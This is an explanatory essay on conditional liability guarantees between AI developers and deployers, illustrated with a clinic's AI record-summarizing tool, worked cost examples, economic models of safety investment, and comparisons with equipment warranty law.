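# Splitting liability between AI developers and deployers through guarantees that depend on safeguards

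## Developers, deployers and the guarantee that depends on safeguards

An AI *developer* is a firm that trains an AI model and supplies it to others. A *deployer* is the firm or professional that uses the model with customers, patients or staff. When a model's mistake injures someone, either of them may have to pay, and they can agree in advance who will cover some of the losses. One such agreement is a *conditional guarantee*, in which the developer promises to cover certain losses only if the deployer has kept stated safeguards in place, such as content filters, a test before launch, logging, or human review of what the model produces. These are called *deployment safeguards* because the deployer controls them. People disagree about whether such promises lead deployers to supervise AI better or mainly let developers avoid paying.

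One company can be both developer and deployer. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts the AI industry into seven stages, from chip designers to end users, and notes that Google alone occupies several. A company that is both developer and deployer has nobody to bargain with, so the guarantee matters only where the two are separate firms.

### A clinic and its note-summarizing tool

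Take a clinic that buys a tool for summarizing patient records. The tool reads a patient's file and the transcript of a visit and produces half a page for the doctor. A developer trained the language model inside it and, to keep the example to two parties, also sells the tool. (In practice a third firm often stands between them, which means another contract and another chance for the cost to move.)

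Only the developer can choose the training data, train the model, decide how thoroughly to evaluate it on medical text, and decide when to replace it with a new version. The clinic may not notice the change. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft visit notes from conversations and are similar to the clinic's tool, and could not get a version identifier for any of them. From January 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will require developers to notify deployers of material updates to some decision-making systems, but its definitions exclude tools that people use solely to summarize information for human review. The clinic would therefore have to negotiate for notice itself. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* (2025) advises buyers to do this and to ask for approval rights over significant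 changes.

Only the clinic can decide which records the tool may read, which filters and prompts stay on, and whether a doctor compares each summary with the file, and only the clinic can train its staff. The trade publication Healthcare Dive collected experts' advice to users of AI scribes, and nearly all of it concerns steps like these. The experts recommended running a pilot before the full launch, treating every note as a draft until a clinician has verified it, reviewing it while the visit is fresh in memory, using the record system's prompts to confirm medications and allergies, retraining staff after updates, and continuing to audit after the pilot ends. The developer can recommend all of this but is not in the consulting room to make sure it happens.

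Precautions by both developers and deployers matter because errors are common. Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through the three scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3 percent of the 565 notes, often in allergy or medication information. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) had more reassuring results. Over 80 percent of the notes in its pilot had no significant errors, though a few carried a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected them.

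Tort scholars generally hold that the *least-cost avoider*, whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, should pay in such a case. Curl and Rozenshtein apply this test to an AI system that produces medical misinformation and find no clear answer. The developer could have trained a more cautious model, the deployer could have added warnings, and the user could have checked. The clinic's situation is similar, which is why sharing the loss is attractive.

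### Who owes the patient, and who bears the cost

Suppose the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, the doctor prescribes amoxicillin, and the patient ends up in intensive care. Judges and juries use tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful injury, including the law on defective products, to decide who the patient can collect from. How the two firms ultimately divide the loss is a separate question. People often confuse the two questions, as if a developer's promise to the clinic were a promise to the patient. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, using the example of Microsoft, which built its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. They argue that corporations like these can negotiate their shares before any harm or in a settlement afterwards, so the split between them is more a matter of contract law than of tort.

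An injured patient usually sues for *negligence*. The patient has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury closely enough for a court to impose liability. The doctor is the obvious defendant because, in most American states, the physician remains responsible for any AI recommendation used in patient care (Medical Economics, 2026).

The patient can also sue the developer under *product liability*, the law on unsafe goods. In a *design defect* claim, the patient argues that the product is unreasonably dangerous even when built exactly as planned, and most American courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits. In a *failure to warn* claim, the patient argues that the maker did not disclose a risk that users could not easily see. Neither claim requires a contract between the patient and the developer. Sharkey (2024), in *Products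 Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces this rule to an early twentieth-century suit against the carmaker Buick, and adds that a developer that disclaims responsibility for products built on its model may still be liable as the maker of a defective component.

In the United States such claims are hard to win. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, studied 51 court decisions on physical injuries from AI and other software. They found that judges were reluctant to apply product law to something intangible, and that some plaintiffs lost because they could show that the software had failed but couldn't identify the design flaw responsible. The patient would do better in Europe, where Directive 2024/2853 counts software and AI as products and imposes *strict liability*, which means that the injured person need not prove carelessness (*Data Governance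 for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

Suppose a patient's damages are $100,000 and a jury puts 80 percent of the fault on the clinic and 20 percent on the developer. Under *several liability*, the patient collects $80,000 from the clinic and $20,000 from the developer. Under *joint and several liability*, the patient may collect the full $100,000 from whichever of them has the money. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a defendant with 1 percent of the fault pays the entire award. If the developer has promised by contract to cover the clinic's losses, the tort verdict doesn't change. The clinic still owes the patient, then seeks reimbursement from the developer. The promise makes a difference to the patient only if the clinic could not have paid without it.

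The terms of a deal between developer and deployer can still affect which defendants stay in an injured person's lawsuit. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a 2023 case that Mello and Guha describe, doctors relied on cardiac screening software that had found nothing wrong with a young patient whose relatives had been born with heart defects. The patient died within weeks. The court let the case against the physicians go to trial but dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, in part because the developer's license left the final decision to physicians.

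Four kinds of contract term are common in such deals. A *warranty* is a promise about how a product will perform, with a remedy if it does not. An *indemnity* is a promise to pay the other party's losses or legal costs if a third party sues. A *liability cap* limits how much one party can owe the other, and a *disclaimer* is a statement that a party accepts no responsibility for something. AI vendors offer few warranties but often cap their liability. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites data from the contract-rating company TermScout showing that 17 percent of the AI contracts warranted that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42 percent for ordinary online software, and that 88 percent of the AI vendors capped their liability. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece for physicians, quotes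 a typical disclaimer: "User assumes full responsibility for all clinical decisions."

Even a clinic that obtains an indemnity may get little from it because of a common exception. Thomson Reuters' *Indemnification clauses in commercial contracts* offers a sample clause under which the paying party owes nothing for claims that arise from the other party's own negligence, which is what the patient will accuse the clinic of. If the doctor should have caught the missing allergy, the exception applies and the clinic gets nothing. If the doctor could not reasonably have caught it, the clinic probably owed the patient little anyway, and the indemnity covers mostly lawyers' fees.

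Mello and Guha suggest dividing liability differently, with developers paying for errors in the model's output and hospitals paying for errors caused by poor deployment or misuse. That works when an error is clearly one or the other, but the missing allergy is both, because the model left it out and the doctor did not notice.

### The parts of a conditional guarantee

A conditional guarantee avoids some of these problems by replacing a vague standard with a list. The parties then argue over whether the clinic did certain named things instead of whether it was careful in general. Some AI contracts already include such guarantees. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that OpenAI's enterprise terms withhold protection from customers who disabled or ignored relevant safety features. The clinic's terms below are invented.

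| Part | What the parties settle | The clinic's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Covered loss | Which harms and costs the developer pays for | Settlements, judgments and legal fees when a patient sues over an omission or false statement in a summary |
| Conditions | What the clinic must do | Test the tool on 200 of its own records before launch; keep the allergy prompt on; have a clinician check each summary against the file; send the developer a usage report every quarter |
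| Proof of compliance | Who must show what, and from which records | The clinic must show that it met the conditions, from test results and review logs |
| Consequence of breach | What the clinic loses if it breaks a condition | Either forfeiture or a causal-link rule |
| Cap | The most the developer will pay | $300,000 per claim |

The patient with the penicillin allergy sues, and the clinic settles for $400,000 after spending $100,000 on lawyers. If the clinic met every condition, the developer pays $300,000 and the clinic bears the remaining $200,000, before any payment from the clinic's own malpractice insurance.

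Suppose the clinic did everything right except that it sent one usage report three weeks late. Under *forfeiture*, a broken condition ends all cover even if the breach had nothing to do with the harm, so the clinic bears the full $500,000. Under a *causal-link rule*, a broken condition defeats a claim only if it could have contributed to the loss. A late report cannot make a doctor miss an allergy, so the developer still pays $300,000. If the doctors had instead switched off the allergy prompt, the clinic would get nothing under either rule.

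Most disputes would probably be about proof. Suppose the log shows that the doctor had the summary open for four seconds before signing it. Whether that counts as checking it against the file depends on how the parties worded the condition and on what the records contain, and the clinic may not have the records. Developers often hold the system logs and performance data that a hospital would need to explain a failure, as Epstein Becker Green reported in *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance*. The clinic would then be asking the developer for evidence, even though the developer saves $300,000 if the claim fails.

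The patient's claim against the clinic is $400,000 in all these variations. But a small clinic with little insurance may be unable to pay that alone, and then the late report costs the patient money too.

### Two predictions

A guarantee that depends on safeguards should give deployers a financial reason to supervise the model. A clinic that keeps the prompt on and reviews its summaries has up to $300,000 of protection per claim that a careless clinic lacks, and it knows in advance what it must do to keep that protection. The developer also stands to lose money, so it has a reason to require safeguards that work and to fix the model when they repeatedly catch the same error. The strength of these incentives depends on the sums involved and on what each side can observe. Deterrence research lends the idea some support. Curl and Rozenshtein report that the certainty of punishment deters people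 far more than its severity. If that carries over, a clinic may respond more to a condition that somebody checks every month than to the remote threat of a lawsuit. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) includes comments from the policy group The Future Society, which similarly argued that shared liability encourages developers, deployers and auditors to be diligent.

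Some predict that developers will refuse to honor the guarantee, because the developer usually writes the conditions and profits when the deployer breaks one. They can point to how AI vendors behave now. Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care* describes vendors that call their product only a tool and try to disclaim liability for any downstream use. A researcher whom Medical Economics (2025) interviewed about AI scribes said that vendors' contracts push responsibility onto health-care organizations. The Future Society, which supports shared liability, also warned NTIA about "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to escape liability. Developers could use a list of required safeguards for the same purpose.

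The worry is greater when the safeguard is human review, because any error that reaches a patient has got past the reviewer. If the contract requires "careful" review, the developer can cite the injury as evidence that the clinic broke the condition. If it requires only that a clinician open and sign each summary, the clinic can comply without reading them, and the developer pays for injuries even though nobody checked the summaries. The guarantee needs a standard somewhere between these two, and it is not obvious that any wording would provide one.

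Still, a guarantee under which the developer pays only some of the time is better for the clinic than a disclaimer under which it never pays. The clinic is worse off only if it gave something up for the guarantee, such as by paying more for the tool or buying less insurance. And if the developer couldn't attach conditions, it would have to cover clinics that switch off every safeguard, so it might well offer no guarantee at all.

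### What would tell them apart

The most direct evidence that a guarantee works would be deployers using more or better safeguards once they have one. A before-and-after comparison should include similar clinics without a guarantee, because careful clinics may be the ones that sign up. The quality of safeguards is harder to measure than the quantity. For example, a signature log shows that doctors sign summaries, but not whether they read them. Researchers could test this by planting known errors in test summaries and counting how many the doctors catch.

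Fewer harms would be better evidence still, but the count depends heavily on the standard used. When Fox and colleagues changed a reviewing model's instructions from strict to lenient, keeping the model and the evidence the same, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. Anyone comparing error rates with and without a guarantee therefore has to apply the same standard to both. They also have to know whether the developer updated the model in the meantime, or they will attribute the model's improvement to the safeguards.

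Further evidence would come from how many claims deployers made, how many developers paid, and which condition the developer cited for each refusal. If the supervision prediction is right, we would expect developers to occasionally refuse a claim because the allergy prompt was off. A run of refusals over late usage reports would be strong evidence for the other side. An absence of claims is harder to interpret. Healthcare Dive found no public malpractice cases over AI scribes, but a physician and attorney it interviewed cautioned that some may exist, since such suits take a long time to surface.

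Both predictions could be right. Clinics might review their summaries more carefully to qualify for the guarantee, yet still fail to collect on it when an error slips through. Patients would be safer, but the clinics would bear the cost of both the extra review and the remaining errors.

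## When a conditional guarantee makes both sides take care

*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage. AI tools often create *double moral hazard* because the developer and the deployer can each prevent some of the same errors, and each saves money if the other does the work. If only one firm has to pay for the errors, it has a reason to prevent them, but the other firm has a reason to stop trying.

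The disclaimers common in AI contracts leave most losses with the deployer, so the deployer has a much stronger reason than the developer to be careful. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes organizations that keep a person in an AI agent's workflow so that someone remains accountable for its mistakes. A small example shows when a conditional guarantee can give both firms a reason to take care.

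### One error, two precautions

Suppose the clinic's summarizing tool has a 10 percent chance each year of causing a serious error that would cost $100,000. The developer can halve that chance with a fix that costs $2,000 a year. The clinic can also halve it by spending $2,000 a year to have doctors review the summaries, though review may not work that well in practice. If both act, the chance falls to 2.5 percent.

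With neither precaution, the expected cost is 10 percent of $100,000, or $10,000 a year. With one, it is $5,000 in errors plus $2,000 for the precaution, or $7,000. With both, it is $2,500 in errors plus $4,000 for the precautions, or $6,500. Taking both is therefore slightly better than taking one, because the second costs $2,000 and prevents $2,500 of expected loss.

If the clinic pays for every error, it reviews the summaries, because doing so lowers the total cost from $10,000 to $7,000. The developer skips the fix because it would gain nothing from it. If the developer instead promises to pay for every error unconditionally, it makes the fix, and the clinic stops reviewing. Either way, the firms take only one precaution, and the total cost is $7,000.

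Splitting the loss doesn't help. If each firm bears half, the second precaution saves the firm that takes it only $1,250, which is less than its cost. When the clinic is already reviewing, the fix is worth its cost to the developer only if the developer bears at least 80 percent of the loss. The clinic needs the same share to justify review when the developer has already made the fix, and no fixed split can give both firms at least 80 percent.

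A conditional guarantee avoids this problem by making the developer pay for errors only if the clinic reviewed the summaries. Otherwise, the clinic pays. Skipping review would leave the clinic with an expected loss of at least $5,000, so it spends the $2,000 on review. The developer then expects to pay for every error that gets past review, which would cost it $5,000 a year without the fix. The fix costs $2,000 and reduces the expected cost of errors to $2,500, so the developer makes it.

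| Who pays for errors | Developer makes the fix? | Clinic reviews? | Developer's cost | Clinic's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic | No | Yes | $0 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| The developer | Yes | No | $7,000 | $0 | $7,000 |
| The developer if the clinic reviewed, otherwise the clinic | Yes | Yes | $4,500 | $2,000 | $6,500 |

The developer will presumably charge for the guarantee. If it adds $4,500 to the annual price, the clinic spends $6,500 in all, $500 less than it would without a guarantee. The developer still has a reason to make the fix, because it receives the same fee whether or not errors occur.

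### Three ways to break it

A developer that wrongly refuses some claims gains less from the fix. If it refuses 30 percent of valid claims, it expects to pay $3,500 a year without the fix and $3,750 with it, so it skips the fix. The dividing line is 20 percent, where the fix saves the developer exactly the $2,000 it costs.

A liability cap has the same effect. When the clinic reviews, the fix prevents an error in 2.5 percent of years, so it is worth $2,000 to the developer only if each error would cost the developer at least $80,000. A $70,000 cap leaves the developer with the same costs as refusing 30 percent of claims. The invented guarantee in the earlier penicillin example paid $300,000 of a $500,000 loss, or 60 percent, which would be too little here. The clinic can at least see a cap when it signs the contract, but it learns about refusals only when it makes claims.

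These thresholds depend on the assumed figures. If the fix cost $500 instead of $2,000, it would still pay for itself with a cap as low as $20,000. Developers can also have a good reason to cap what they pay. Xu and colleagues point out that a faulty model update can hit many customers at once, and adding more customers does not average that risk away. But a cap that protects the developer from ruin can be much higher than one that makes the fix unprofitable.

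The clinic keeps reviewing in both cases. Even if the developer refuses every claim, review lowers the clinic's expected cost from $10,000 to $7,000. More supervision by deployers therefore can't show on its own that a guarantee is working, because a worthless guarantee would produce just as much review. One would also need to know whether the developer had improved the model.

The third failure is on the clinic's side and arises when nobody can check whether doctors reviewed the summaries. If the developer has to pay unless it can prove they didn't, the clinic can save $2,000 by skipping review and still collect. The developer makes the fix, but the guarantee is now in effect unconditional. If the clinic instead has to prove that they did, it never collects, so it reviews to protect itself and the developer skips the fix.

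However, the developer doesn't need to catch every skipped review. With the fix in place, a clinic that skips review causes $5,000 of expected losses. If the developer can prove the omission in more than 40 percent of claims, the clinic expects to bear more than $2,000 of those losses, and review is cheaper. That threshold is fairly easy to reach when review leaves a record, but hard to reach if the contract requires doctors to have read carefully.

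The condition can also become outdated. If a new model had only a 3 percent chance of a serious error, review would prevent $1,500 of expected loss but cost $2,000, and a guarantee written for the old model would still require it. Xu and colleagues suggest requiring human review only when the loss it is expected to prevent, judged from the agent's actions so far, exceeds its cost. When they tested controls of this kind on 1,000 records from coding agents, the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases fell by 72 percent. They estimated those losses using rules they wrote themselves, because there is no history of insurance claims for AI agents yet.

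### If buyers could see the developer's care

The example assumes that the clinic can't tell whether the developer has made the fix. If it could, the firms wouldn't need a guarantee. A clinic that paid for all errors and already reviewed its summaries would gain $2,500 a year from the fix, so it could offer the developer, say, $2,200 to make it. Both would be better off, and the total would be $6,500.

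But the clinic can't inspect what it would be paying for. The developer could take the $2,200 and do nothing, and an error the following year would prove little, because errors happen even with the fix. The auditors of AI scribes who couldn't even obtain a version identifier had a similar problem. A guarantee is useful because the clinic only has to trust that the developer will pay, and doesn't have to judge the developer's work.

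The example also assumes that one of the two firms bears the whole loss. If half of injured patients never sue, errors cost the firms only half as much, and no contract between them would make the second precaution worth taking for either firm.

### Manufacturer residual liability

A legal rule can also create this structure, without a contract. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes such a rule, *manufacturer residual liability*, for accidents that result from a robot's decisions. Operators and victims bear the losses that their own negligence causes, and the manufacturer pays for the remaining losses, even if the product had no defect. The operator is the person using the robot, which corresponds to the deployer.

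In the model, x is the operator's care and y is the victim's. X and Y are the efficient levels, at which a little more care would cost exactly as much as the harm it prevents. Under the model's assumptions, courts use these levels as the legal standard.

| Operator's care | Victim's care | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| x < X | y ≥ Y | The operator |
| x ≥ X | y < Y | The victim |
| x < X | y < Y | The operator bears a share θ, and the victim bears the rest |
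| x ≥ X | y ≥ Y | The manufacturer |

The share θ depends on the local law of negligence. It is 1 where a careless operator pays regardless of what the victim did, 0 where a careless victim recovers nothing, and in between where courts divide the loss by fault. Guerra and colleagues show that the value of θ doesn't affect how careful the operator and the victim are, because both meet the standard of care in equilibrium.

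The manufacturer decides how much to spend on research, r, which lowers the expected loss, (wz/r)pL. Here w and z measure how much the operator and the victim engage in the risky activity, p depends on their care, and L is the size of the loss. If the operator or the victim is negligent, the manufacturer's only cost is r. If both take due care, the manufacturer also bears the expected loss, so its total cost is r + (wz/r)pL. Since it expects them to take due care, it minimizes this total by spending on research until (wz/r²)pL = 1. At that level of spending, which is also the best for society, the last dollar of research prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

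Unlike some earlier models of product safety, this one doesn't need buyers who can recognize a safer product and will pay more for it. The manufacturer's price has to cover its expected liability, so in a competitive market a safer robot is also cheaper, and even a buyer who knows nothing about safety will choose it.

The rule would cover more than the product liability claims available to the penicillin patient. Guerra and colleagues want it to include *design limitations*, meaning accidents that occur when a robot encounters a situation its makers did not foresee. Plaintiffs wouldn't need to identify a flaw in the software, and several American plaintiffs have lost because they couldn't. Unlike a guarantee between two firms, the rule would let a blameless victim collect directly from the manufacturer.

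Under this rule, though, an operator that takes due care pays nothing for the remaining accidents, so it has no reason to limit how much it uses the robot. A clinic might summarize 40,000 visits a year instead of 10,000, including visits where the summary is barely useful, and leave the developer with four times the risk. The paper's solution is a fee for each use, equal to the expected liability from that use. AI developers could easily charge such a fee, since many already charge by usage. In the clinic's case, the developer would price the guarantee per summary instead of per year.

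### Why the developer should be the one left paying

A reversed rule would make the deployer pay for all losses except those caused by the developer's negligence. Guerra and colleagues doubt that this would work, because a court can't easily tell how much research a manufacturer should have done. *Liability or No Liability?* (Parisi, 2023) extends the argument to other third parties that control a risk, such as the operators of toll roads and swimming pools. Negligence law can't encourage precautions that courts are unable to verify, but whoever bears residual liability still has a reason to take them, because preventing accidents saves them money.

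This suggests that a conditional guarantee should make the easily checked precautions its conditions and leave the remaining losses with the firm whose care is hard to check. Keeping the allergy prompt switched on is a good condition because a log can show it. The quality of the model's training would be a poor condition because it is hard to check. Human review falls in between, since a log can show that the doctor had the summary open for four seconds but not how carefully the doctor read it.

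Parisi adds that a residual bearer has a reason to monitor everyone else's care, since proving that someone else was negligent frees it from paying. A toll road company in that position would install cameras. Guerra and colleagues similarly expect makers of surgical robots to build in decision logs. Victims would do less to gather evidence because they can collect without proving that the operator was careless, but the manufacturer would do more and often has better access to it. Operators who know about the logs would be more careful.

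This is a point in favor of conditional guarantees, but a developer with a reason to collect evidence of carelessness doesn't necessarily have a reason to prevent it. In the numerical example, a developer that honors its guarantee expects to spend $4,500 a year. If the clinic stops reviewing and the developer can prove it, the developer spends nothing, so it would do best to notice the lapse in January, say nothing, and produce the logs after an error in June. A clinic could protect itself with a clause that bars the developer from relying on any breach it detected but didn't promptly report. The clinic would also want someone other than the developer to decide disputed claims, since the fix stops being worthwhile if the developer can get away with refusing a little over a fifth of valid claims.

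Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that no one had observed their rule in practice and that they could offer only theoretical conjectures about it. They also leave out robots that run without any human role. If AI tools reach that point, the deployer will have few safeguards to maintain as a condition of the guarantee.

### A safety floor for the deployer alone

Instead of using the payments, a legislature could require the deployer to make its product safe enough. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that this can make the product less safe than having no rule. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares such a rule to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks.

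In the simplest version of the model, the developer brings the technology to a safety level g, which costs it g². The deployer then raises it to a final level s, which costs it (s − g)². For each firm, each further unit of safety costs more than the one before. Suppose the product earns 4 for each unit of final safety and the firms split this equally. The developer's payoff is then 2s − g² and the deployer's is 2s − (s − g)².

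The deployer moves last. Another unit of safety earns it 2 and costs it 2(s − g), so it stops when it has added 1. The developer can predict this, so it expects a final safety level of g + 1 and a payoff of 2(g + 1) − g², which is highest when g is 1. The final product then has a safety level of 2, and each firm earns 4 − 1 = 3.

Now suppose a regulator requires the final product to reach 1.6 and holds only the deployer responsible. The product is already at 2, but the rule gives the developer a reason to do nothing. If it does nothing, the deployer will still raise the product from 0 to 1.6, because earning 3.2 and spending 2.56 leaves it 0.64, which is better than leaving the market. The developer then collects its own 3.2 without spending anything, more than the 3 it had before. Doing a little work would not help the developer either, because until g passes 0.6, the final level stays at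 1.6 and the developer's effort only saves the deployer money.

| | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Floor of 1.6 on the deployer only | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Floors of 2 on the developer and 4 on the deployer | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With these numbers, any floor between 1.5 and 2 backfires. A floor below 1.5 changes nothing, because the developer would earn less by coasting. A floor slightly above 2 makes the product safer, but the developer does just enough to keep the deployer from quitting, and the deployer's payoff falls to zero. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every fixed split that gives both firms a share, some floor below the unregulated level backfires.

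In the full model, the firms bargain over the split after the regulator announces the floor and before either invests, which can change the result. If they agree to give the developer 39 percent, it does better by investing 0.78 than by coasting, and the product stays at 2 despite the floor of 1.6. Their combined payoff would be about 5.9 instead of 3.84, but the developer's own payoff would be only about 2.5, so it would refuse this split unless the deployer also paid it a fixed sum.

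Bargaining doesn't always prevent the problem. In one case from the paper, the firms choose the split that maximizes their combined payoff. Rescaled to the numbers here, the floor is 1.96, the developer's share rises from 50 to about 88 percent, and final safety drops from 2 to 1.96. This counts as backfiring, but the decline is 2 percent, compared with 20 percent in the table. Backfiring also occurred in simulations with other standard ways of modeling a bargain.

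The last row of the table gives their more hopeful result. If the regulator sets suitable floors for both firms, the product becomes safer and both firms earn more. The firms don't choose these levels on their own because each bears the full cost of its effort but receives only half of the revenue from it. A fixed split fails in the clinic example for the same reason. Each firm would do more if it were sure the other would too, and the floors provide that assurance.

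A contract can resemble regulation that sets a minimum safety standard for the deployer alone or for both the deployer and the developer. A disclaimer with a list of required safeguards is like the first, since it lets the developer expect the deployer to do the work and costs the developer nothing. A conditional guarantee is closer to the second, as long as the developer really pays.

### Competing deployers

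*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the same problem with one developer and several competing deployers, and finds no backfiring. The firms spend money on safety training data, and the deployers bear the cost of accidents. The developer invests first. Each deployer then negotiates an access fee with the developer, decides how much to add to the developer's investment, and competes with the other deployers for customers.

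Each deployer in this model has a target level of safety. If the target is 100 and the developer's work is worth 30, the deployer adds 70, or all 100 if the developer does nothing. A legal floor of 80 has no effect, because the deployer would reach 100 anyway. A floor of 120 makes the product safer, and the developer does at least as much as before.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier paper's simplified costs and its treatment of competition and bargaining. Two differences seem to matter most. First, in the model of Laufer and colleagues, the deployer adds the same amount however little the developer did, so the developer can't slack off without lowering its own revenue. A floor changes that by guaranteeing that someone will make up the shortfall. Tsoy's deployers already make up shortfalls, so a weak floor gives the developer no new assurance. Second, the developer in the earlier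 model receives a share of revenue agreed in advance and gains nothing by saving the deployer money, whereas Tsoy's developer negotiates its fee after investing and can charge for part of what it saves the deployers.

But the developer can charge deployers for only part of the value of its data, so it may still invest too little. Suppose the developer and the deployers have equal bargaining power, the deployers pay by subscription, and the developer has to quadruple its data to double the data's value to a deployer. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the developer collects a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's total profit, provided that the deployers are still adding some of their own. The products end up just as safe because the deployers make up the shortfall, but each deployer pays separately for work that the developer could have done once for everyone. Deployers, by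 contrast, generally invest more than would maximize the industry's profit, because they compete with each other.

In one of Tsoy's extensions, the developer and each deployer negotiate over both the fee and the deployer's safety investment, knowing what the developer has already invested. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the deployers to the developer in this setting, neither safety nor profits change, because the developer raises its fees to match. Firms that can see and bargain over each other's care don't need a guarantee, just as the clinic wouldn't need one if it could watch the developer make the fix. The result gives good reason to expect guarantees to matter little between sophisticated firms that audit each other, but less reason to expect this when a clinic buys software.

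Both models assume particular formulas for costs and revenue, and nobody has tested either against what developers spend. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer writes that his model "is not a measure of any existing law." Tsoy assumes that all deployers are alike and that regulators enforce the rules perfectly, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Both also assume that the deployer can see how safe the developer's AI model is before deciding how much safety to add. A clinic that doesn't know which version it is running can't adjust its review to match, and may not learn that the developer has cut back on safety until errors start reaching patients.

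## Building equipment: warranties that require a certified installer

A heat pump can fail because the factory built it badly or because a contractor installed it badly, and years later it may be hard to tell which. Makers of heat pumps, roofing and home batteries often attach conditions to their warranties for this reason. They may require that a qualified contractor install the product and that the owner register it by a deadline and maintain it. Some offer longer coverage when a contractor they have certified does the installation.

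The maker is much like an AI developer, because it controls the product and promises to pay. The deployer's role is split between the contractor, who does the work, and the homeowner, who holds the warranty and may lose it if the work is bad. A clinic can order its doctors to keep the allergy prompt on, but a homeowner who knows nothing about refrigerant can only pick a contractor, and a certificate should make that choice safer.

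A certificate is also a useful condition because it is easy to check, but it only shows who did the job. Someone has to inspect the work to find out whether it was done well. Unless the maker does this at the time of installation, the first person to do so may be the technician the owner calls when the unit breaks down.

### What an American maker can refuse to pay for

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975, which governs written warranties on consumer products (FTC, 2015). These products include household equipment such as furnaces and air conditioners, even after a contractor has attached it to the house.

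The Act bans *tying*, which means making warranty coverage depend on the customer using a particular brand of part or a particular company's service. The FTC's rule, *Prohibited tying* in the eCFR, allows such a condition only if the maker provides the part or service free or has obtained a waiver. A maker also breaks the law if its wording would lead a reasonable customer to believe that such a condition applies.

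Suppose Northwind sells a heat pump with a ten-year warranty on parts, provided the owner pays a Northwind dealer to service it every year. The owner pays an independent technician instead, and in the sixth year the compressor fails. Northwind can't refuse the claim merely because the technician wasn't a dealer, but it can if it shows that the technician caused the failure, for example by adding too much refrigerant.

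This is a causal-link rule, and it puts the burden of proof on the maker. The clinic in the invented guarantee had to show that it had met the conditions, but Northwind's customer does not have to show that the technician did a good job. If the evidence is unclear, Northwind pays. Owners therefore don't lose their cover over trivial lapses, but a maker that can't tell bad servicing from bad manufacturing will pay for some of both. It could get better evidence by having the heat pump log its refrigerant pressure.

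It is less clear how the rule applies to the first installation. A condition that the installer hold a state license doesn't name a company, so it isn't tying. A condition that the installer be "Northwind-certified" is more likely to count as tying. The FTC's examples concern repairs, maintenance and replacement parts, but the general ban covers any service "identified by brand, trade, or corporate name." An owner who bought the unit separately and then had to pay a Northwind-certified contractor to install it could argue that this was a tie. Northwind may not need the condition, because it can exclude damage that it can show was caused by bad installation. To show that, it needs evidence about the work, and a certificate provides very little.

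The tying rule does not address deadlines. If Northwind's warranty required registration within 60 days and the owner registered on day 75, the owner would need another legal argument to keep the coverage, even though registering late cannot damage the compressor.

Insurers do reject claims because of conditions like this. In Renewable Heating Hub's *Failed Heat Pump Install*, a British household describes complaining to its installer about a faulty heat pump, commissioning two independent reports, and then discovering that the installer had gone out of business. The insurer behind the guarantee rejected the claim because the household had not contacted it within 30 days of the problem arising. A notice period can be reasonable, since some faults get worse with time, but this household had spent that time pursuing the installer, as most people would first. Another customer, whose solar installer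 had also closed, complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles disputes between British consumers and insurers. In that case, the insurer had refused the claim by citing terms that required the installation to be complete and fully paid for.

American companies have continued to write terms that the tying rule prohibits. In 2018 the FTC sent warning letters to six sellers of cars, phones and game consoles. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *FTC warns against warranty conditions that violate Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act* quotes terms including one that required customers to use the company's own parts to keep their warranties intact. A term like that can save a company money even if no court would enforce it, because an owner who has used other parts and believes the term is valid won't make a claim.

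AI software for summarizing patient records is not a consumer product, so the Act would not stop a developer from writing a forfeiture clause or making the clinic prove that it met every condition. Equipment warranties also do little for injured outsiders, because they generally pay only for parts and sometimes labor. If a badly installed furnace poisoned a guest, the guest would have to sue the contractor for negligence or the maker under product liability, whether or not the owner had registered the furnace on time.

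### A test of certificates in Britain

American warranty law determines who pays after a failure, but it doesn't show whether certified contractors do better work. Two British insulation schemes provide some discouraging evidence on that question.

Under the Energy Company Obligation, British energy suppliers have to pay for insulation and other improvements, mostly in low-income homes, and they recover the cost through customers' bills. The fourth version, ECO4, began in April 2022. The similar Great British Insulation Scheme began in March 2023 and ended on 31 March 2026, according to *Summary of the Great British Insulation Scheme May 2026* (2026). By March 2025 the two schemes had paid for £4.2 billion of work in 304,500 homes. About 28,000 of these had received external wall insulation and 45,200 internal wall insulation. The installers had to be certified and provide 25-year guarantees.

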